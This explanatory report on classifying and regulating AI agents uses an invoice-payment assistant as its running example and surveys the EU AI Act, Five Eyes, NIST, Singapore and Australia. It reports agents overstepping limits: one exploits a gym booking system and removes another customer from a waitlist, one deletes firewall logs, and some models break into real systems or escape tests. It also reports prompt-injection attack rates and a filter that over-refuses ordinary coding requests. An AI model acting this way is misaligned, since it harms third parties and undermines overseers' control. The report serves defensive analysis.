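The agencies' software-patching scenario shows how such an agent can cause harm while following instructions. An organisation gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install patches on company devices. A malicious insider from outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and do some harmless-sounding tidying up, and the agent also deletes the firewall logs. The agencies class this as a behaviour risk, but it would fit almost as well under privilege. The agent could delete the logs only because its permissions allowed it, and the system never checked whether the employee had the right to make the request.

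Outsiders can also turn a coding agent against other organisations. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code into carrying out espionage against roughly 30 targets worldwide. Liu and colleagues write that the agent did 80–90% of the work autonomously. The targets couldn't have protected themselves by classifying their own agents correctly, because the agent belonged to someone else, so protection against such attacks depends largely on the agent's developer.

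One relevant measurement is how often a model refuses requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports a test of 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate but sensitive ones in Claude Code. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, the model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. Newer models don't always refuse malicious requests more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, reports that the model refused them at the lowest rate of the models compared.

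### Browser and computer use

An agent that operates a browser can usually do whatever its user can do while logged in. Anthropic points out that an attacker who gains influence over such an agent could exploit its ability to visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Staufer and colleagues rate browser agents as riskier than chat products because they can run in the background, start in response to events and make transactions directly.

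In the best-known case, which involved no attacker, an Australian asked an OpenClaw agent to book a morning gym class. The agent found a weakness in the gym's booking system and used it to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which moved its user from fourth place to third. When the user asked it to undo this, it replied that it couldn't add the person back, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The press reported the case in August 2026, but the AI Incident Database dates it to 30 April and lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the model allegedly involved.

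The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats the incident as an example of goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, and describes the shortcut as specification gaming, achieving an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. The user probably couldn't have prevented it with a list of permissions, because they had an ordinary customer's access to the booking system and the gym had never meant to let customers remove each other. A rule that the agent must ask before changing anything on a website might have helped, but only if the agent's request made clear whose place it would take away.

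### Business workflow and customer service

A customer-service agent needs to look up accounts and often to change them. It usually works through ready-made connections to other software, so the risk depends heavily on how those connections are configured.

In the agencies' scenario, an organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and retrieve account information. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing what the component can access. The system checks permissions only at startup, so an attacker who breaks into the component can use sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time. The agents that handle billing and refunds sit in the same poorly separated environment, so the attacker reaches them too, even if the first agent has sorted every ticket correctly.

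Published attack tests for this kind of work are fairly reassuring. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, has a benchmark of prompt injections that worked in its public competitions. None succeeded within 15 attempts in the scenarios where Claude Fable 5.1 worked through tools. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on connectors, its links to services such as email, and the model scored 0.963 for robustness, down from an earlier 0.998, according to VentureBeat. Neither test would have found the fault in the support-ticket scenario, because the tests measure how a model responds to hostile text and the fault was in the permission checks.

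### Payment and trading

An agent that pays bills or trades needs access to an account with money in it. Privilege is the main concern because the size of the loss depends directly on what the bank lets the agent do.

In the agencies' privilege scenario, an attacker who broke into a minor tool could approve payments through the procurement agent. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because an outsider with no right to approve a payment gets a trusted agent to approve it. Other agents have come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it, which makes the damage worse.

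Accountability is also a problem when several agents share the work. The agencies describe a payment process with separate agents for planning, retrieval and execution, each of which has access to only its own part. When the process approves something it shouldn't, the records are scattered across the agents, and investigators may struggle to identify which decision was wrong. Version 3 would be easier to audit because one agent reads the invoice and pays it.

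Payment agents can also lose money without any attacker. In a 2025 trial called Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The model sold some items for less than they cost and, for a time, told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. A trading agent could make equally simple mistakes with much larger sums, often too quickly for anyone to approve each order.

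Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, discusses a public test in which about 6,000 attempts to subvert an AI assistant all failed. Willison accepts that developers have made prompt injection much harder, but advises against deploying a system in which an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a better method might succeed. A bank transfer to a criminal is often irreversible in practice, which is a good reason to keep the 500-euro limit on version 3 even if version 3 passes every test.

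### Physical operation

Vehicles, robots and industrial equipment need sensors to perceive their surroundings and motors to move through them. They typically fail by misjudging an object or a situation. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 of its driverless cars after some hit gates, chains and similar barriers.

A physical agent with no access to email, customer records or money could still kill somebody. Approval steps are less useful here than for payments, because a car can't wait for a person to approve each turn of the wheel. Safety depends much more on testing the machine's behaviour beforehand and giving it a safe way to stop.

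The agencies wrote their guidance mainly for agents built on language models, and none of their five scenarios involves a machine that moves. The behaviour category fits a driverless car reasonably well, but anyone assessing such a car would learn more from road safety engineers than from a list of cyber security risks.

### Coordinating other agents

A coordinating agent may need few tools of its own, but its authority to assign work to other agents lets it affect everything they can access.

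In the agencies' structural scenario, tightly linked agents handle planning, retrieval and execution. A small coordination flaw makes them repeatedly plan the same work and pass each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. In this state, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system, and the trust between agents helps the damage spread to confidential data. It would be hard to trace the failure to a single agent.

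#### When nobody checks the whole job

Teams can also make worse decisions even when every agent does its own part competently. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In the software experiments, a project manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message each other. The researchers used five Claude models and ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

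One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested each finished program on another 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 people, so even a program that made no unnecessary treatments would cost an average of

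(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models don't always make worse teams, as a second job showed. The agents had to build a news recommender that attracted many views while keeping misinformation out of its top 50 articles, and again the two goals conflicted. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a company can't assume that a team is safe because the same model did well alone, or because the team did well at another job.

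Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to each other. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' records and note whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Across all the models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. After the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to 0.039, which means that the behaviours account for

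(0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 ≈ 84%

of the gap. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The explanation is plausible, though, because each coder had instructions to work on one module. An agent that stays within its assigned task is usually doing what its owner wants.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped a little with some models, and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This combination brought the sepsis results back to about the single-agent level on every model, but it left a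 gap of 8 points for the recommender with Opus 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues also had larger teams of agents write consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent did, but the gap was smaller for most other models. An independent ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 teams' score above the single agent's.

All these teams ran on Claude models, and the software jobs were designed with conflicting goals, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. Even so, a firm that splits version 3 among several agents would be wise to make one agent or a person responsible for checking the whole payment against the original invoice.

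### Attack rates by kind of work

If function predicts risk well, agents doing some kinds of work should be consistently easier to attack than agents doing others. The most direct evidence comes from developers' prompt-injection tests, but few developers publish results by kind of use. VentureBeat found such results for Claude Opus 4.8 in four kinds of use, for GPT-5.5 in one, and for Google's Gemini 3 models in none. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than its underlying model, for only four of the 30 products in their index.

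In early 2026, an agent's function seemed to greatly affect how vulnerable it was to attack. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards only reduced the 78.6% rate to 57.1%.

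These figures also show that repeated attempts aren't like repeated rolls of a die. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − 0.822²⁰⁰ ≈ 100%

Since the measured figure was well short of that, some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others, even within computer use.

Newer models don't follow the same pattern. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against four models in Anthropic's September 2026 tests, with extended reasoning on and without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

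| Model | Coding | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was an automated system that had trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The browser attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7. Because the attacks differed, comparing figures across a row is risky. Even so, if the kind of work decided the outcome, the models should have similar strengths and weaknesses. But with the stronger attacker excluded, Fable 5.1 did worst at coding and best at computer use, while Sonnet 5 did worst at computer use.

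The order can change even for one model, depending on the test. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 in computer use and a 0.3% chance in coding. With an attacker that adapts, the success rate was higher in coding than in computer use. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its adaptive tests overstate the risk, because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact system they plan to attack.

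Fable 5.1's poor coding results are due to a filter for dangerous hacking requests, which often reacts to ordinary programming and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered when the attacker was stronger. The type of work affected the risk only because of how Anthropic had set up the filter.

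Changing an agent's model or adding safeguards can affect its vulnerability to attack more than changing the kind of work it does. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, summarises browser tests in which attacks succeeded in about 80% of environments with Opus 4.6 and in 1 of 148 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later. Safeguards alone cut the figure for Opus 4.6 to about 7%. Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards stopped every browser attack on Fable 5.1 in the September test. A firm that sorted its agents by function in February and never looked at the model again would have a badly outdated idea of which agents were easiest to attack.

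### Function against permissions and exposure

These results support a common-sense objection to sorting agents by function, which is that reviewers should ask about an agent's permissions and exposure to untrusted content rather than its purpose. Versions 2 and 3 of the invoice assistant, for example, have the same function but different authority to make payments.

The agencies come close to saying this when they write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. Their procurement, support-ticket and patching scenarios also involve broad access, though only the procurement scenario illustrates privilege. Anthropic similarly describes any agent as exposed to prompt injection if it can both read private data and act for its user.

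A simple calculation shows how much permissions matter. Suppose 10,000 forged invoices reach version 3 over several years and one in a thousand gets past its checks. With a limit of 500 euros per payment, the expected loss is at most

10,000 × 0.001 × 500 = 5,000 euros

Raising the limit to 5,000 euros would raise the maximum expected loss to 50,000 euros without changing the agent's function or its exposure to strangers.

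The usual reply is that function determines which permissions an agent's owners ask for. Someone who wants invoices paid will ask for access to the bank, and someone who wants software repaired will ask for a command line. The agencies also rely on function when they define privilege compromise as an agent gaining more access than is "necessary for its function", so a reviewer has to know the agent's job to tell whether its access is excessive. Permission to delete files may be essential for an agent that clears out old backups but alarming for one that answers questions about holiday leave.

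Function can also matter when permissions stay the same. In the sepsis experiment, the safety lead was one of the eight coders and had the same file tools as the rest, so a list of permissions would not have distinguished it from them. Only its assignment differed, and that difference improved the results on most models.

Another weakness of permission lists is that they record the access people think an agent has. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cyber security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records that found no other cases as serious. The mistaken connection made the harm possible,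 which is a reason to look at access. But the task also mattered, because a model with the same connection that was asked to translate a contract would have had no reason to attack anything.

The objection is right that the size of a loss depends more on an agent's access than on its function. A reviewer who could know only one thing about an agent should probably ask what it can change without approval. But people usually know an agent's function before they know its access, and often before anyone has built it. Function is therefore most useful for drafting the list of permissions, while the risk assessment should use the access the agent is actually given.

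Version 3's job requires reading the mailbox, looking up suppliers and making small payments, but not changing a supplier's bank details. If the agent can change them anyway, a convincing email could lead it to replace the correct account number with a criminal's, and every later invoice from that supplier would pass the check. A reviewer who knows only that the agent has "write access to supplier records" might approve that access, but one who compares it with the job has a reason to remove it.

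## Finding the laws and official guidance that apply

After comparing version 3's permissions with its job, the firm can look for the rules that cover it. The European Union's AI Act is binding law. The other main sources are guidance: security controls that the US standards institute NIST is preparing, advice from the security agencies of five countries, and frameworks from Singapore and Australia. They define agents differently, so one can cover an assistant that another doesn't.

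### Agents under the EU's AI Act

The Act has no category for agents. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The system infers from its input what outputs to produce, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and these can affect a physical or virtual environment.

The European Commission argues that this definition and the definition of general-purpose models in Article 3(63) are enough to cover agents, because an agent is an AI system that typically contains a general-purpose model. The rules for those models then apply to the model's provider.

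The Commission says "typically" because people use the word "agent" for many things. AlphaGo, for instance, would count as an AI system but has no general-purpose model inside it. In April 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the rules a little differently, saying they cover agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). That description suits an agent that can do almost anything on a computer better than it suits version 3, which may be too narrow to count as a general-purpose system.

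#### Duties already in force

The Act bans AI that harmfully manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. The Commission thinks developers may have to build safeguards into agents to comply. A sales agent told only to sell more might start pressuring confused customers because doing so increases sales, so its developer would have to rule out that tactic beforehand.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required transparency from AI systems that interact with people or generate content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The summary adds that if a provider can't be certain whether its agent will deal with people, the agent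 must disclose itself by default wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

Version 3 doesn't currently write to anyone. If the firm let it email suppliers about incorrect invoices, each email should make clear that an AI system wrote it for the firm. The provider must also ensure that machines can detect that the content is AI-generated. The European Commission (2026) announced that systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. The guidelines recognise an exception for strictly technical industrial content that only a few professionals will see, but it wouldn't cover emails sent outside the company.

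#### High-risk uses

Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, or because of its intended use. Arthur Cox, another law firm, lists the relevant areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic practices.

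These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of generated content, for systems already on the market in August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed areas of use |
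| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so version 3 is probably not high-risk. Raising its limit from 500 to 50,000 euros wouldn't change that, but a small change of purpose might. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, "worker" covers more than people with formal employment contracts, and managing workers includes evaluating them and allocating work. Some of the firm's suppliers may be freelancers. If the firm asked the assistant to score them on price and reliability and then gave the next job to the highest scorer, the assistant could become high-risk.

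An exception covers systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. Mayer Brown explains that pointing a manager to relevant data could qualify, but making a specific recommendation wouldn't. The assistant could therefore find a freelancer's old invoices but not advise the manager to drop the freelancer. A provider that relies on the exception still has to register the system in an EU database.

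Whether a general-purpose system counts as high-risk depends largely on what its provider intended it for. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the draft guidelines treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

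If another company changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, that company legally becomes the provider. The original provider must then give it technical documentation, a description of known failures and some access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk use.

#### Where autonomy and tool use count

Autonomy and tool use matter more when the European Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Systemic risk comes from the most advanced capabilities. It could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and could spread widely through the products built on the model. Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for the decision, and the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

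The provider of such a model has to assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers who use the code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. These providers must also test what the model can do when given tools and a harness, which a test of single replies would miss.

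All these duties fall on the company that provides the model. The firm with the invoice assistant has none of them, although it decides what the agent can do with its bank account. It is slightly odd that autonomy can bring extra duties for a model, which does nothing until software calls it, but doesn't make version 3 high-risk.

#### Do the existing definitions suffice?

One complaint from the Commission's critics is that agents might fall outside the definition of an AI system altogether. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*).

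This worry has some basis because the definition's examples of outputs don't include actions, but "such as" leaves the list open. A tool call is something the system generates, and a call that pays an invoice influences an environment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) supports the Commission on this point, noting that legislators chose a technology-neutral definition to avoid updating it for every new design. A company would struggle to argue that version 3 isn't an AI system.

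The other complaint is that the Act covers agents but handles them badly. Gardhouse and colleagues think it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company's role is easy to identify. They illustrate the problem with the later phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with an AI shopkeeper. After improvements, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

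A test in one office was clearly a poor guide to performance in the next. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure for many agents because their tasks have no single correct answer. An image classifier either recognises a cat or doesn't, whereas an agent running a shop can stock popular drinks, answer politely and still go bankrupt.

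This second complaint is much stronger. The Commission's definitions may be sufficient, but few of the Act's duties could still apply to an agent with access to a bank account. The Commission's position is also less settled than "the definitions are sufficient" suggests, because it describes its views on agents as preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

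#### Whether laboratory tests are exempt

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. This boundary has become important because OpenAI's models recently broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and models from Anthropic and Google got into other companies' systems during tests.

Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) think the exemption puts these tests beyond the Act's reach. But the Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers' duties to manage systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus and describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on the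 market, which makes it awkward to apply to an unreleased model.

Soares also says that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the Act after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing code. If the Act did require a report, at least some of its duties apply to tests.

The Commission may soon have to defend its view formally. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it is preparing investigations of both companies that could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The incidents might count as failures to assess risk during internal research, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. In early December the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

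The exemption is unlikely to help a firm much if it only uses a model. Testing version 3 on a real mailbox and bank account would be hard to describe as laboratory research.

### NIST's planned control overlays

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems of all kinds. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting the controls that matter, modifying them, adding advice and filling in details the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to review an account's permissions.

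NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes.

| Use case | Description |
|---|---|
| Generative | Creates new content, such as text or images, from a user's prompts |
| Predictive | Analyses past data to predict outcomes, trends or behaviour, for example to review CVs or decide on loans |
| Single agent | Decides and acts autonomously, with limited human supervision, to achieve complex goals |
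| Multi-agent | Several agents do this together and coordinate their actions |
| Developers | Links the controls to NIST's existing advice on building AI securely and preventing misuse of powerful models |

The developer case is about a company's role and the others are about kinds of system, so a company that trained a model and sold an agent based on it would need two overlays.

The line between predictive AI and agents isn't obvious either. A program that automatically approves loans makes decisions with real consequences, yet NIST puts it under predictive AI. Presumably it isn't an agent because it doesn't plan or pursue a complex goal. For controls on access to money, though, whether the program can pay out the loan may matter more than whether it is an agent.

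In October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the presidential order on terminology. The five use cases stayed the same, so the project's use of "Super Intelligence" includes programs that sort CVs. Older documents keep their original titles.

There is little to apply so far. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and released an annotated outline of the predictive overlay as a discussion draft in January 2026. The project's page lists no overlay for single agents or multi-agent systems, and no finished overlay for any of the five cases.

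A firm that wants to secure version 3 now can use the general catalogue. NIST considers the catalogue's controls a common foundation for managing risk in AI systems too, and many organisations already use them. The firm would have to adapt the controls itself, which is work that an overlay should save.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate published the May 2026 guidance with its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance mainly covers agents built on large language models, so readers would need other guidance for the fixed payment script.

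The guidance defines an agentic AI system as having one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the world, make decisions and take actions. One agent is enough, so the guidance covers version 3. The agencies distinguish agentic AI from generative AI, which produces content for people to use or act on. They also list differences between agentic systems and traditional LLM systems, including agentic systems' long-term plans and ability to achieve objectives that nobody has fully specified.

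The advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is hard to reconcile with the controls the agencies recommend elsewhere in the document for high-stakes actions, such as requiring several agents to agree and a person to approve. An organisation that strictly followed the advice would never need those controls. The document's conclusion suggests a milder reading, in which organisations start with clearly defined low-risk tasks and put reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

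Even on the milder reading, version 3 is a poor candidate for a first agent. The agencies recommend that organisations classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and a payment of 500 euros, though small, is hard to reverse. They also want a person to approve any high-impact action beforehand.

They also advise organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. This may be the most useful advice in the document for the invoice firm. The fixed script could pay every invoice that matches an approved order, and version 2 could prepare the others for a person to check. This would save much of the same labour without letting a language model move money.

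### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI lists common features of agents, such as planning and acting over several steps, instead of choosing one definition. Versions 2 and 3 have these features and version 1 doesn't.

Singapore's general AI framework, from 2020, would separate versions 2 and 3 more clearly because it distinguishes systems by human involvement. Its label "human-out-of-the-loop" applies when nobody oversees the execution of decisions or can override the system. Version 3 comes close when it makes small payments, though the firm can presumably still cut off its access to the bank.

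Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on agentic AI in June, as part of its technical standard for AI in government. The addendum is for government agencies, but a company could use parts of it. In it, "AI agent" and "agentic AI" mean different things.

The Digital Transformation Agency defines an AI agent as a software component that perceives inputs, keeps or updates an internal state, and uses tools to achieve defined goals within its permissions. Agentic AI is a "system pattern" in which coordinated agents or AI systems carry out a series of actions independently. The pattern includes an orchestration layer, which coordinates one or more agents, governs their use of tools, and builds in human oversight.

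The phrase "one or more" blurs a distinction that otherwise seems clear. Version 3 looks like a component because it has only one agent, but its harness controls the tools and refers large payments to a person, which is much of what an orchestration layer does. A government agency with a similar assistant would be safer treating it as agentic AI and following the whole addendum.

The agency also describes three kinds of oversight:

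- **Human in the loop:** a person approves sensitive actions beforehand.
- **Human on the loop:** a person supervises in real time and can pause or override the system.
- **Human out of the loop:** people carry out periodic audits and check a sample of actions afterwards.

The agency gives payments as an example of sensitive actions that should be approved beforehand. Version 2 follows this advice. Version 3 follows it only above 500 euros, although the agency's example makes no exception for small amounts.

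### Comparing the definitions with how agents work

In *Mind the Gap*, Jego and co-author Marcel Osmond conclude that none of the eleven official definitions they examined describes agents precisely enough. They judged the definitions against accounts of how agents work in documentation from six developers (Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta). They also wrote their own definition by combining the points on which that documentation most clearly agreed.

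They found four recurring errors:

- **Human-like descriptions:** definitions refer to reasoning and judgement, although a language model produces its output by predicting text.
- **Counting agents:** the European Data Protection Supervisor and a report from the European Commission reserve "agentic AI" for systems of several agents, although one agent with the right tools can do just as much damage.
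- **Levels of autonomy:** the EU, NIST and Singapore treat autonomy as a matter of degree, when the real change comes from putting a model in a loop with tools.
- **Learning and memory:** guidance from New South Wales describes agents that learn continuously, but the model in a typical agent stays fixed, and the software simply adds stored text to its prompt.

Jego and Osmond argue that these errors lead regulators to regulate the wrong things. Rules about an AI's supposed judgement cover too much harmless software and miss the decisions about permissions, prompts and sandboxes that determine what an agent can do. Their argument is persuasive for the invoice assistant, because the most important fact about version 3 is its connection to the bank.

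The point about counting agents is the strongest of the four. If the firm split version 3 into three agents, the European Data Protection Supervisor's label would change even if the new system had the same access to the bank.

The objection to levels of autonomy goes too far, because autonomy does come in degrees. Versions 2 and 3 both run a model in a loop with tools, so a yes-or-no test of structure would treat them as the same, but they differ in how much they can do without approval. Jego and Osmond's own definition includes "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree, and it describes agents as "perceiving" and "planning", much like the definitions they criticise.

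They also misread the EU's Act when they describe a provider as the creator of the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act separates providers of models from providers of systems. A company that builds an agent around someone else's model can be a system provider, so the Act has a role for it, though dividing responsibility remains difficult.

The choice of texts is uneven too. One of the eleven is a press release from a private bank, and another is an academic paper on AI that follows treaties. For Singapore, they examined the 2020 framework, although the one for agentic AI had come out two months before their article. The four errors they identify are a useful checklist for reading a definition, but they would need a better sample to support the claim that all official definitions fail.

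### Placing the three invoice assistants

The table lists the instruments. The Australian row covers an assistant run by a government agency, since the addendum is for government.

| Instrument | Version 1, chat only | Version 2, every payment approved | Version 3, pays up to 500 euros alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI system, probably general-purpose; could be high-risk if its provider doesn't limit its purpose | AI system, probably not high-risk | AI system, probably not high-risk |
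| NIST's planned overlays | Generative | Single agent, with a case for generative | Single agent |
| Five Eyes guidance | Outside, as generative AI | Covered | Covered, but hard to reconcile with the low-risk advice |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Australia's addendum | Outside | AI agent, possibly agentic AI; meets the advice on payments | AI agent, possibly agentic AI; goes against the advice on payments |

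Version 1 is the most likely of the three to count as high-risk in Europe, even though it can't do anything by itself, because an employee could paste in a pile of job applications and ask for a ranking. If its provider presents it as a chat assistant for any office task, the draft guidelines would include recruitment in its intended purpose. The provider can avoid this by limiting the product to invoices, provided the instructions, contracts and advertising all match.

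Version 2 falls between two of NIST's use cases. It fits the description of an agent because it chooses its own searches and drafts payments. But NIST's agents work with "limited human supervision", and a person approves every payment version 2 prepares, so one could reasonably call it a generative assistant whose output is a draft transfer. The agent overlay would still be the better choice once it exists, because version 2 reads a mailbox that strangers can write to and decides what to look up next. If the generative overlay has controls for checking the content of a draft, the firm could add those.

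Version 3 is clearly an agent throughout the table, but the AI Act, the only binding law listed, imposes few requirements on it. A firm that consulted only the Act might conclude that an assistant with access to its bank account needed hardly any safeguards. The Five Eyes and Australian guidance both point to approval before payment, though neither obliges a private firm to require it.

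## Setting a risk tier

Because the AI Act imposes few requirements on version 3, the firm has to decide for itself how many safeguards are enough. Organisations often do this by giving each system a risk tier, such as low, medium or high, which determines the controls it must have.

A functional label isn't enough to set the tier. All three versions are invoice assistants, but only version 3 can send money to a criminal without anyone's approval. The label "AI agent" doesn't help much either. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that it can mean a chatbot that suggests replies for a person to review or a system that changes live software without approval. Tiering schemes therefore consider other factors, mainly how freely the agent acts, what it can access and how much harm it could do.

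### Autonomy by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. The paper illustrates its five levels with a hypothetical agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. Each time, the user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out.

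| Level and user's role | How the agent handles the request | Control the user keeps | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports while the user does the research | Every action needs the user's request or approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2, collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Can take over the agent's work at any point | OpenAI Operator |
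| L3, consultant | Does most of the work, but asks which topics to pursue and whether its sources are reliable | Can give feedback and request changes | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4, approver | Works alone until it needs a password or agreement on the report's format | Approves consequential actions and can specify which ones need approval | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5, observer | Delivers a finished report, including its own data analysis | Can read the logs and use an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research system |

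The agent's abilities are the same in every row, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent can be at L1 if it has to wait for instructions, while a weak agent can have high autonomy if it runs continuously without supervision, as in their example of an agent that can only use a calculator.

The same role name can mean different things in different scales. *Defining AI Agents* also describes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant", at level 2, is an AI that helps only when a person asks. In Feng's scale, the consultant is the user, at level 3. A supplier that advertises a "consultant-level" agent could be using either scale.

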